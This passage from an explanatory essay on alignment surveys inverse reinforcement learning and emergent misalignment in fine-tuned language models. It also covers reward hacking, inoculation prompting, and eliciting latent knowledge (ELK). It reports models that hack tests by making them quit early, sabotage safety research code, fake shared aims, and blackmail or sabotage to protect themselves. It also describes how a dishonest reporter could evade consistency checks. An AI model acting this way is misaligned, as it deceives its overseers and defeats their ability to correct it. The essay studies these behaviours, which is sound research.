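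But the method needed many labels. In an easier reaching task, where the demonstrator circled the wrong place, 80 tasks with 100 labelled states each closed 50% of the distance. Closing 93% took 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled states each, or 12.8 million labels. When the labels missed regions that the second robot might explore, the network sometimes inferred a reward that the robot could exploit.

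The bigger obstacle to using this method on people is getting the labels. Schwarzer and colleagues took the true rewards from a simulator, but with people, someone has to judge what each person really wanted. That judgement is the extra assumption, and the learner will copy any predictable errors in it, just as the toy critic copies the rater's errors. The method also requires new demonstrators to make the same kinds of mistakes as those in the training data.

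### Assuming something about rationality

Mindermann and Armstrong propose adding *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Nobody can derive these assumptions from observation alone. The most common is that people are noisily rational, meaning they choose each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value.

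This assumption fails if mistakes are systematic. Suppose Ben takes two matches in nine games out of ten. A noisily rational player would do that only if taking two were worth ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2 units more to him. Since taking two loses, the learner infers that Ben wants to lose, and watching more games makes it more confident.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly how far real behaviour can depart from each of the standard models before the inferred reward becomes wrong. They think no model of human behaviour will ever be completely accurate, because that would require answers to many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science. So it matters a lot whether a small error in the model leads to only a small error in the reward. Schwarzer and colleagues cite a result showing that, in tasks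 with continuous actions, an arbitrarily small error in the model can lead to an almost arbitrarily large error in the reward.

A weaker assumption is a limit on how badly each person does. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) studies which rewards can be recovered from several imperfect demonstrators whose limits are known. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, and we assume that Ben's cousin, who has the same goal as Ben, gives up at most 0.3 of a win per game. The cousin takes one match in 80% of games. If the cousin wants to win, they give up 0.2 per game, which is within the limit. If they want to lose, they give up 0.8, so we can reject that reading. But the limit has to be right. If we had assumed the same limit for Ben, we would have rejected the true reading, because he gives up a whole win every game. Such a limit also can't rule out "he wants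 nothing", because someone who wants nothing never gives anything up.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) suggests *resource rationality* as an inductive bias, which means assuming that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention. Ben, for example, may find it tiring to think a move ahead. Mindermann and Armstrong had already considered related ideas, which they thought might explain many biases in theory but would be extremely difficult to apply in practice.

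Even a learner with a good model of mistakes has to separate what people want for its own sake from what they want as a means. If Ben takes two matches because he thinks holding more helps him win, a learner might conclude that he values matches for their own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an environment in which confusing the two even slightly leads to severe misalignment, because an AI that maximises the learned reward pursues the means at the expense of the end.

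### Seeing the situation as the person sees it

Ben may also have misunderstood the rules. If he thinks that whoever takes the last match loses, then he wants to win, plays perfectly well and believes he has won every game.

Rane, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, study mistakes of this kind. Their first example is a pedestrian who stands in a bike lane while waiting to cross the road. An observer who assumes that the pedestrian knows about bike lanes might conclude that they want a bicycle to hit them. The observer would do better to jointly infer what the pedestrian wants and how they picture the street.

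In the standard approach, the observer looks for the reward R that best explains a path ζ, assuming the person knows how the world works. Rane and colleagues instead estimate

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃),

where T̃ is the person's own, possibly simplified, picture of how actions lead to results. They also give a bound on how much an observer can lose by ignoring T̃. It is proportional to γ/(1 − γ)², where γ measures how much the person cares about the future. That factor is 90 for γ = 0.9 and 9,900 for γ = 0.99, so the potential loss grows quickly when people plan far ahead.

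A test of the idea used simulated walkers in three small mazes. Each maze had a pink goal, a yellow goal and solid blocks with lighter squares, called notches, that a walker could pass through. Some walkers treated the notches as solid. In the hardest case, the walker preferred pink, but only one maze had a route to pink that avoided the notches, so it went to yellow in the other two. The standard method inferred with high confidence that the walker preferred yellow, while the joint method correctly inferred that it preferred pink.

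The researchers then showed the same paths to 100 people. In the hardest case, 70% correctly said that the walker preferred pink, and in the other three cases 98–99% were right. People's judgements had a correlation of 0.97 with the joint method and 0.76 with the standard one. These correlations are rough because they rest on only four cases, but the two methods clearly differ on the hardest case, where most people agreed with the joint one.

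The joint method still needs an assumption about rationality, namely that people plan sensibly given their picture of the world. It also relied on Rane and colleagues to specify in advance that a walker might overlook notches, and to ask the participants directly whether the walker knew about them. On a real street a person could have overlooked countless things, and a learner without human concepts would have no basis for choosing which to consider first.

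People can usually guess one another's preferences from behaviour, and their guesses tend to agree. Armstrong thinks this is because we share an innate ability to model other minds. In *Dehumanisation errors*, he describes this ability as a roughly universal way of inferring preferences from behaviour, and counts departures from it as errors. He doesn't think it comes from pure logic, because it also leads people to see motives in the weather and the stock market. He expects that if we met aliens, each side would misread the other's motives, however much information it had.

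An AI might borrow this ability instead of rediscovering it. In *preferences and biases, the information argument*, Armstrong suggests that if an AI already understands human concepts, it might be enough to refer it to a collection of psychology research and tell it to treat the research as roughly true. A language model has been trained on that research, along with millions of stories in which people explain what someone wanted and why they failed to get it, so a short pointer may be enough to pick out what Ben wants. But, as with honesty, a pointer to what an onlooker would say he wants is probably about as short. The two pointers pick out different goals if Ben has been letting his sister win all along and is good at hiding it.

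## What fine-tuned language models show about which concept is learned

A language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people are like, so it already has many concepts of character. Fine-tuning it on a small set of examples can show which of these concepts the examples select. In some experiments, the examples selected a much broader concept than they seemed to teach.

### A narrow lesson with a broad result

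Jan Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The users hadn't asked for it, and the answers didn't mention the flaws. Afterwards the model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make money quickly or arguing for eradicating humanity. When training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave broadly, researchers call it *emergent misalignment*. Experts surveyed before the result came out failed to predict it.

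The effect also occurs outside code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments using questions in eight other areas, including health, law and car maintenance, each with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer. Training on either kind of wrong answer made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, but training on the correct answers didn't. When a user asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice began its list with robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. A version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests also became misaligned, so the loss of safety training can't be the whole explanation.

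Training on the car examples produced something closer to "be malicious" than to "give bad advice about cars". Both rules fit the examples equally well, and most people would call the rule about cars simpler, since bad car advice is all the examples show.

### Forcing the narrow solution

Perhaps the network just couldn't learn the narrow rule. Soligo, Turner, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tested this in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, using bad medical advice. They added a penalty for changes in the model's behaviour on other subjects, so that training minimised

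loss on the medical examples + λ × D(new model, original model, on other subjects).

The loss measures how badly the model predicts the training answers. D, the *KL divergence*, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are (zero if they are identical), and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With the penalty, the model learned to give bad medical advice and behaved normally elsewhere, so the narrow solution exists even though ordinary training doesn't produce it.

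Soligo and colleagues then asked why, and compared the two solutions on *efficiency* and *stability*. Efficiency is the loss a solution reaches for a given weight norm. To measure it, they scaled the change that fine-tuning had made to the model up or down and recorded the loss on the medical examples at each size. To measure stability, they mixed random noise into the change and recorded how quickly the loss rose. The general solution reached a lower loss at the same size, and its loss rose more slowly as noise was added.

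Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the general solution needs a change of norm 10 to reach a given loss and the narrow one needs 14. Weight decay penalises the square of the norm, so the penalty is 100 for the general solution and 196, nearly double, for the narrow one. The experiment this example illustrates is one of the few in which researchers have measured the simplicity of two neighbouring concepts in a real language model.

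Soligo and colleagues also found that moving the original model in the general direction changed its predictions on ordinary web text more than moving it in the narrow direction. This suggests that the general concept already affected the model's predictions before fine-tuning, so training only had to select it.

A model that had already learned the narrow solution drifted back to the general one when it was trained further on the same medical examples without the penalty. None of those examples showed misbehaviour on any subject other than medicine, so the drift came from the learning method and from what the model had learned earlier.

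Changing the training process doesn't seem to help much. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice, using several schedules for the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Some schedules repeatedly raised the rate, which can move a model from one solution to another. No schedule produced a much less misaligned model at a similar or lower training loss. In most of their experiments, misalignment rose as the loss on the narrow examples fell.

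### Simplicity or accuracy

The narrow rule applies only "if the question is medical", so a model following it can fail to recognise a medical question and give good advice. Training penalises every such error, because all the training examples in the experiment are medical. The general rule avoids this penalty because it has no condition to check.

The cost can be large. Suppose the narrow rule misses 2% of medical questions. When it recognises a question it gives the bad answer a probability of 99%, and otherwise 1%. By the same calculation as in the 50-bit example, the misses cost it an extra

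0.02 × (6.64 − 0.01) ≈ 0.13 bits per example,

or about 800 bits over 6,000 examples. The general rule would win by that margin even if both rules were equally short.

Neither of Soligo and colleagues' measures fully excludes this explanation. Noise would presumably make the condition misfire more often, so the narrow rule would look less stable. It would also have a higher loss at a given norm. Measuring the narrow solution's loss with no limit on its norm would separate the explanations. If the loss falls to that of the general solution, the condition only adds complexity, and if it never does, the condition also reduces accuracy. In practice both effects probably matter, and both favor the general solution.

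Some evidence suggests that weight norm doesn't fully explain why models prefer the general solution. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models to give unsafe advice in one area and measured how often they gave it in that area and in others. They plotted the two rates on a *probit* scale, which converts a percentage into a distance along the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For each pair of areas, the points for different models and training settings fell close to a single line. If models preferred the general solution mainly because it needs smaller weights, stronger weight decay should make the line steeper. But in the one model where they varied weight decay, the slopes differed by at most 0.13 for any pair. This is only weak evidence against the norm explanation, since weight decay may have little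 effect over a short fine-tuning run.

Restricting training to part of the network made more difference, and the effect depended on which part was trained. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the first three layers, the line relating unsafe do-it-yourself advice to unsafe medical advice had a slope of 0.63. When they trained only the last three layers on the same examples, the slope was 0.37. If both models start with 20% unsafe do-it-yourself advice and unsafe medical advice then rises from 50% to 84%, unsafe do-it-yourself advice rises to about 42% in the first model and 32% in the second.

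Sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) spread even further. A model that learned to be sycophantic about law was about as sycophantic about money or sport, no matter which layers the training changed.

### How broad the broad concept is

Fine-tuning datasets that make a model misaligned may teach it different concepts rather than a single concept of evil. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They left out questions from the area a model had been trained on. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often misbehaved in very different ways. One dataset may therefore teach something nearer to "deceive people" and another something nearer to "encourage dangerous acts", both of which are broader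 than the training examples.

A few ordinary examples can also make the misbehaviour look narrow again. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) tests several ways of containing it in Qwen2.5-7B. These are some of the results for bad medical advice, each from one training run.

| Training | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers to medical questions |
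|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice only | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| Penalty for departing from the original model | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| 5% harmless examples added, chosen to discourage misalignment | 1.5% | 52.4% |
| A prompt telling the model to be evil | 9.8% | 52.5% |

The penalty made the model worse at the medical task because it was applied to the medical examples themselves, unlike the penalty Soligo and colleagues used. The harmless examples worked much better. They came from other subjects, where "be malicious" and "give bad medical advice" lead to different answers, and the model seems to have learned the difference.

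But a model may have learned a different condition from the one we would expect. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on recipes that contained poison if the dish was fish and were otherwise harmless. The model never gave a misaligned answer to the usual test questions. But when "I feel bored on a road trip" was changed to "a fishing trip", a model trained with 20% poisoned recipes gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time. When asked how to make quick money in the maritime industry, it did so 4.3% of the time.

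This model learned a rule with a condition, because the data required one. But the rule was roughly "be malicious when the sea comes up", which is much broader than "put poison in fish recipes". The harmless recipes kept the model's misbehavior to contexts involving the sea, but didn't limit it to poisoning recipes.

The effect was larger when Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt told it to write them as Python strings. Models trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations also still misbehaved after such cues. Wang and colleagues had found that about 200 harmless examples were enough to remove the misalignment. But without the right cue in the test, we can't tell whether a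 model has lost the concept or only learned when not to use it, and this limitation also applies to the figures in the table.

### A new character or a damaged one

Wang and colleagues looked for what fine-tuning had changed inside GPT-4o using a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. They compared about two million features before and after fine-tuning. The one that controlled the misbehaviour best was a feature they called the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better.

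*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found that fine-tuning on four unrelated kinds of bad data relied on the same small group of internal directions, which was present before any fine-tuning. Removing those directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had never been fine-tuned produced misalignment rates of up to 45.4%.

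These results fit the idea of a pointer well. The model already has a concept of a malicious speaker, and a few thousand examples are enough to select it. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced such persona features back to web pages and found many stories about villains and domination among them. Fine-tuning on those pages didn't reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers based on the same material did. So knowing about villains isn't enough, and training also has to connect the concept to how the model answers.

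Other researchers think fine-tuning mostly damages the model's existing character. Tagade and Zhou (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, found that after fine-tuning, models described themselves inconsistently and recognised their own writing at about chance level. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that a model also partly loses its ability to keep characters distinct.

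If damage is the main cause, we can learn much less from emergent misalignment about which concepts are simple. One result does suggest damage. Zhang and colleagues trained models on real chemistry answers from an online forum, and even the highest-voted answers caused some broad misalignment, though less than the most downvoted ones. It is hard to see why good chemistry answers would suggest a malicious speaker. But when Domingues and colleagues trained models on the same questions with good answers, they found almost no misalignment. So damage may contribute, but the content of the answers matters too.

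### When the bad behaviour is permitted

In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it to use in teaching a security class. The broad misalignment largely disappeared on the standard questions. The model had still learned to write the same code, but a helpful teacher's assistant would also write it in response to these requests.

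In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested the same idea under reinforcement learning. *Reward hacking* means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in how it is calculated, for example by making a test program quit before it can report a failure. The researchers told a pretrained model about such tricks, through invented documents or through its prompt, and then trained it on real coding tasks where they knew the tricks would work.

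The model learned to hack, and it also changed in ways that nobody had rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' aims. When it was asked to work on AI safety research code, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Later safety training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

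Then, in a technique called *inoculation prompting*, the researchers added a line to the training prompt that presented the hacks as acceptable. The model still hacked more than 99% of the time, but its misalignment on other tasks fell by 75–90%. The reward and the hacks were the same, so the line had changed only which broad concept the hacks fitted. A model that hacks without permission is cheating, but one that hacks with permission is doing what its instructions allow, which gives it no reason to sabotage anything.

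In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B and 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong. Models that learned to hack with permission ended up about as well behaved as models that never learned to hack. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from permission in another replication, so the effect may depend on the model or the tasks.

Jose and Stastny also tried giving permission in advance. They trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model came to believe, or at least say, that hacking was fine, and it held to this view in debates. But this made the model more misaligned after it learned to hack. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that hadn't seen the documents.

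They suggest that such documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character. Documents that linked hacking to particular ethical views did lead the model to adopt those views once it hacked, which supports this explanation. A developer therefore can't tell which concept later training will select just by asking the model what it believes.

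Giving permission in the prompt also has limits. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found in four settings that asking for an unwanted behaviour during fine-tuning reduced how much of it the model learned. Another 2025 paper, also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, shows that the behaviour easily comes back if a later prompt tells the model "You are evil". Dubiński and colleagues found that even harmless prompts can bring it back if they resemble the training prompt, including some with the opposite meaning. The model had partly learned to be malicious after a certain kind of prompt.

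### Making good character the cheaper concept

If text about villains makes a malicious character easy to select, text about well-behaved AI might do the same for a good one. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), varying only the text about AI. They then described difficult situations and asked the models to choose between a good action and a bad one that would help an AI keep or gain power.

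A model trained on ordinary web text chose the bad action 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI lowered the rate to 31%. The rate was 9% when about 1% of the text was invented documents in which AI systems behaved well, and 51% with documents in which they behaved badly.

The researchers wrote the documents around the same situations as these questions, so the model might have learned individual answers. But the good examples still lowered the rate from 40% to 6% on a second set of questions, for which the researchers had written no documents. The difference also remained after further training as an assistant. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model chose badly 34% of the time and the model trained on good examples 9%. However, choosing between two written options is an easy test, and a model could pass it by learning how a good AI is supposed to answer.

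In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used harder tests, in which a model working as an agent could blackmail someone or sabotage research to protect itself or its goal. They think Anthropic's Claude 4 models failed such tests because their safety training had covered mostly conversations, so in other settings the models fell back on expectations about AIs from pretraining. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

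Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have) and stories about admirable AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In these experiments, the improvements also lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Kutasov and colleagues trained the model on about 10,000 cases very like the tests, in which it always declined to misbehave, but misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also explained the values behind the choice, it fell to about 3%. Conversations in which the model advised a user facing an ethical problem worked equally well with far less text, although they looked much less like the tests. The rule "Don't do this in this kind of situation" fits the first set of examples perfectly, and the explanations may have made a broader concept fit better.

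Li and colleagues, whose cheese experiment showed that earlier training on documents can determine what a model learns from ambiguous examples, also tested how models behave when given information that they are about to be replaced. Qwen2.5-32B still misbehaved in 48% of cases after fine-tuning on good conversations that included written reasoning. When the model was first trained on documents explaining the intended character and then fine-tuned on good conversations, the rate fell from 68% to 5%. Training on the documents and then on conversations without written reasoning also reduced misbehavior more than training only on conversations with it.

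### Good character or whatever fits the feedback

These experiments support a hopeful argument. People have written so much about honesty and decency that a language model already has a concept of a good character. A developer can't give examples of every situation, but if most of the examples fit that character, the model may learn all of it, including parts that nobody demonstrated. Emergent misalignment would then be the same tendency, but with examples that fit a bad character.

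But a model that learns some parts of a concept doesn't always learn the rest. Baines and colleagues trained models on text about all seven rules of their trading charter, then on examples of only five. Even the better model followed the other two rules only 53% of the time, against 19% for a model that hadn't read about the charter. Another followed them 37% of the time, against 26% without the reading.

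Later training can also weaken a model's good character. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) further trained two of Li and colleagues' finished models on harmless, unrelated data. One had been trained on the documents before fine-tuning and the other had not. Misbehaviour rose back towards its original level in both, although the model trained on the documents was more resistant. There was only one run per model.

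The more serious objection is that human writing contains many broad characters, and feedback determines which of them the model learns. Many are honest people, but others are flatterers, cheats, and officials who obey only the letter of a rule. If raters reward pleasant falsehoods, a flatterer fits the rewards better than an honest person does, and the model already has an equally ready concept of a flatterer. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) makes a similar point about what models have read about AI. Most chatbots in that text behave well, but experts often discuss how easily they can be made to misbehave. A model could therefore take either sincerity or secret deception as the natural way to play an assistant.

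In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested what happens when rewards conflict with a model's character. They used *character training*, which teaches a model a consistent character, usually from a written description. They taught a model a short constitution through documents, examples and reinforcement learning, then rewarded it for breaking some of the rules. The model learned to break them, though in one of two settings it learned more slowly than a model without character training. A model trained on a constitution without the relevant rule was slowed about as much, so the rule itself didn't cause the slowdown.

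In that setting, the model nearly always argued in its written reasoning that its rules didn't cover the case. The concept "follow the constitution" had become something like "find a reading of the constitution that permits what is rewarded", a nearby concept that still sounds like the original.

### From fine-tuning to reinforcement learning

Most of this evidence comes from training on written examples, which contain a lot of information. For example, someone who writes bad advice on purpose may leave traces of malice in every sentence. A reward contains much less information, so it might seem less likely to teach a model a broad character.

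Wang and colleagues tested this by rewarding OpenAI's o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning, for giving incorrect advice. It became broadly misaligned, and in its reasoning it sometimes referred to playing a "bad boy" persona. The rewards can't have contained a description of such a character, so it must have come from the model. Wang and colleagues conclude that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", as we would expect if it needs only a short pointer.

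Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. Wang and colleagues studied reward hacking on real coding tasks and found more deception and sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment. In Baines and colleagues' trading experiment, earlier reading had much less influence when the model learned by reward without written reasoning. Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that good character lasted. These studies used different models, rewards and amounts of training, so they don't yet show when a character learned from text will last.

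These experiments all started from models trained on an enormous amount of human writing, and some of the reinforcement learning was brief, with Jose and Stastny's runs usually lasting 24 steps. A system trained almost entirely by reward, like the maze agents that learned to value colours and shapes, might have no concept of a good or bad character to select. The toy chatbot falls between these cases. Its world-model may contain a concept of good character that the critic can use, but the critic doesn't favour that character until the rater's rewards train it to.

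## What methods that rely on simplicity can and cannot do

A developer who doesn't want the rater's rewards to determine which concept the system learns can add a penalty that favours the intended concept, try to keep the system from learning the nearby one, change the training cases, or look for the right concept inside the model. Most of these methods still work only if the intended concept compares favourably with the nearby one in some respect.

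### Penalties on the question-answerer

In the diamond vault example, the human simulator and the direct translator both answer every training question correctly. To choose between them, the developer can add a penalty to the reporter's training objective, and training should then select the one with the smaller penalty. A penalty on program length selects the simulator whenever the translator is longer, so Christiano and colleagues looked for penalties that would favor the translator more reliably.

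One candidate is a penalty on computation time. The simulator has to reason through a person's whole picture of the situation to answer even one question, while the translator only looks up the answer. But the lookup also takes time, and in a large enough predictor it can take longer than the simulation. Suppose simulating the person takes a billion steps and the translator has to read one in every thousand of the predictor's variables. With 10¹¹ variables, the translator is ten times faster than the simulator, but with 10¹³ it is ten times slower.

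The translator has another advantage, though, which may grow with the predictor. The hard part of interpreting a video is working out which explanation fits it best. The predictor has already done this, so the translator can reuse the result, while the simulator has to do the inference from scratch.

This helps only if the training questions require difficult inference that the translator can skip. An encrypted message, for example, is too hard for both reporters, so it doesn't separate them. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that a clever set of questions would give the translator a lasting advantage, and they considered this approach much more promising than the length penalty. They would also have accepted a reporter that contained a translator and used it only some of the time, because they thought getting that far might be the hardest part.

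Another penalty uses the order of the predictor's computations. The predictor computes the video last, and the simulator needs that video, whereas the translator can read whether the diamond is still there from an earlier stage. The developer could therefore penalize the reporter for all the computation needed to produce the variables it reads, as well as for its own. Suppose a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and the picture later rips. The translator can answer "gone" as soon as the predictor has computed the theft. The simulator also needs the predictor to compute the rip, because the rip determines what the viewer will think.

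But it can also be clear what people will believe before it is clear what will happen. Suppose a thief first tampers with the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is compromised, we can predict that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the thief will take it. A reporter can save time by stopping as soon as it can show either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. If this shortcut ever saves time in training, the penalty favours it, and the reporter will miss this theft.

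Christiano and colleagues also considered penalising reporters that work with many different predictors. A translator fits one predictor and produces gibberish with any other, while a simulator needs only the video. However, a simulator could avoid this penalty by storing a description of the predictor it expects and producing nonsense when paired with a different one. That description takes little space if the predictor is simple, like a simulation in which many atoms obey the same few laws.

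### Checking answers against each other

The penalty on inconsistency compares the reporter's answers across many situations. Suppose the vault's computer sometimes accesses the same part of its memory repeatedly. This often corrupts the camera, and the predictor represents that fact. People can notice the memory access but don't know what it does. When it happens, the predictor assigns a probability of 49% to tampering and 1% to a successful defence of the diamond, while people would assign 1% to each.

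The diamond therefore appears safe on video about half the time. When it does, a person watching has two equally likely explanations, so the simulator divides those cases evenly between them.

| Reporter | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both | Both, if the two were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | Under 1% | 6% |

In the simulator's answers, tampering and a safe diamond almost never occur together, although nothing in the vault connects them. The pattern comes from reasoning backwards from the video, which either one would explain on its own. Penalizing such patterns favors the translator.

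A dishonest reporter could respond by finding the patterns that its imitation of people produces and adjusting its answers to cancel them. It would need to know where people's expectations are wrong, which seems to require running the whole predictor many times. But a model only twice as large as the reporter's model of people might reveal most of the important errors, and running it would add negligible computation if the predictor is a trillion times larger. People are also wrong about some real patterns, so an honest reporter could look less consistent to them than a dishonest one.

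This approach could still work. The dishonest reporter doesn't know which other situations the checker will compare with this one, just as a suspect doesn't know what the police have asked an accomplice in the next room. Keeping false answers consistent across an enormous number of possible comparisons might take more computation than telling the truth. Christiano and colleagues called their own argument against this approach "very far from watertight".

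### A reporter that answers at random

After publishing the problem, Christiano's organisation, the Alignment Research Center, offered prizes for solutions and received 197 proposals. *ELK prize results* describes some that start from two situations with identical videos, where the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. The simulator has to give the same answer in both situations, while the translator gives different answers. So the developer could reward reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes.

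The counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's state as a *random seed*, the starting number for a random-number generator. It predicts what a person would consider possible after watching the video, then uses the seed to pick one of those possibilities. Suppose 1,000 situations lead to the same video, the diamond is missing in 100 of them, and a viewer would put the chance of theft at 10%. The reporter scrambles the predictor's state into a number from 1 to 10 and answers "gone" when it gets a 1. It says "gone" about as often as the translator does, but on average it correctly reports only 10 of the 100 thefts and raises 90 false alarms.

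If simulating a person is much simpler than translating, then simulating a person with this trick added is also much simpler than translating. The reward was meant to favour answers that depend on what happened, but it favours answers that depend on anything in the predictor's state.

Other entrants suggested rewarding answers that are useful to another AI, for example in guessing the predictor's state. Random answers are harder to use, but the reporter can turn its answers into a code. When people can't check the answer to a question, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon, the reporter can give whichever answer conveys the most information to the other AI. Leaving out irrelevant questions doesn't fully fix this, because when tampering is possible, the video leaves many questions about the vault itself unanswered, including whether anyone has tampered with it.

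Another proposal requires answers to change smoothly. In a hypothetical series of thefts, the thief raises the fake picture faster each time, until one attempt fits between two frames of the video. The simulator's answer then switches from "gone" to "safe", although the theft has barely changed. But the developer has to measure the size of a change by the predictor's internal state, and a predictor might store its knowledge as sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence would barely alter that state but would greatly change the facts it describes, so honest answers would also change suddenly.

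### Stopping early

Developers can also try to end training before the nearby concept replaces the intended one. In *What Values May an AI Learn?*, Skade suggests getting the critic to learn good values early and then stopping its training before it learns to value reward directly.

In the 50-bit example, if the intended rule is the shorter one and 1% of labels are wrong, it stays ahead for about 620 labels. A developer who stops after 300 gets the intended rule with a lead of about 26 bits. If the intended rule is the longer one, it never leads, so there is no good time to stop.

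Stopping too soon can also fail, because networks trained on the handwritten digits relied on shape only at intermediate amounts of data. The training scores don't show when that stage ends, because they improve when the network switches to the nearby rule.

The main drawback is that the critic learns nothing more from raters after training stops. A critic that has seen 300 ratings will judge long programs poorly, even if it has the intended goal. In Skade's chatbot, the world-model also keeps training while people use the chatbot, so the lists of numbers that the frozen critic reads would gradually change in meaning, unless the developer froze the world-model too and gave up its later improvements.

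A more ambitious version is meant to preserve early honesty as training continues. The developer first trains a reporter for a simple predictor, for which translation may be the shortest program. As the predictor grows, the developer penalizes only changes to the reporter, so updating an honest reporter should incur a smaller penalty than replacing it with a simulator. The Alignment Research Center compares this to an optimistic view common among machine-learning researchers, that a system trained to be honest early will stay honest because staying honest takes only small updates.

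The hope fails if the predictor develops a second way of representing the world while keeping the old one. The honest reporter then needs a new dictionary, even if the second representation contributes very little to the predictions. If the dictionary takes two billion bits and a human simulator takes one billion, adding the simulator takes fewer bits. The reporter could then translate whatever the predictor represents in the old way and simulate people for the rest.

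### Withholding information about raters

Skade also suggests keeping the AI from learning about reward and how developers train AI, and ideally keeping its world-model from representing the raters at all. This makes the nearby rule longer, because the critic might need perhaps a million bits to build a concept of the rater's beliefs, instead of 50 bits to point to an existing one. With 1% of labels wrong, the nearby rule would need about 12 million labels to overcome that disadvantage.

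In practice the protection could end much sooner, because the critic can predict some of the rater's mistakes without a complete model of the rater. "This rater rewards long answers" is a short rule, and the rewards are evidence for it.

Without knowledge of people, the toy chatbot would also lose most of its usefulness, since its world-model exists to predict what users will say. Some intended concepts would need longer descriptions too, because "what the user wants" and "the instruction as intended" both refer to somebody's mind. Honesty should be affected least, because facts such as the capital of Australia don't depend on the rater.

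Developers could remove text about AI training from a language model's data. When Tice and colleagues removed most discussion of AI, their models chose bad actions less often. But a model that knows nothing about AI training would help little with AI research, and it might learn about training later from its users or the web.

The prize entrants proposed a more automatic filter, which compresses the predictor's state until the reporter can no longer work out what people will see but can still answer questions. However, the most compact summary might be a person's conclusions, because they leave out everything in the predictor that means nothing to people. The summary would then contain the mistakes the filter was supposed to remove. The Alignment Research Center wasn't sure any program could compute such a summary in practice, and it expected a real compressor to translate in some places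 and imitate people in others.

### Training on the cases that expose the mistake

Other methods change the data so that the nearby concept scores badly. The mouse in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mazes could always head for the corner with little penalty because ordinary training maximises the average score, and the mazes where this was a mistake were rare.

In *minimax-regret training*, an adversary picks the mazes where the agent's regret, its shortfall from the best possible score, is largest, and the agent trains to keep it small. A good average over all mazes can then no longer hide failures in rare ones. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary can pick only mazes with the cheese away from the corner, which raises the mouse's average regret from almost nothing to as much as 1.

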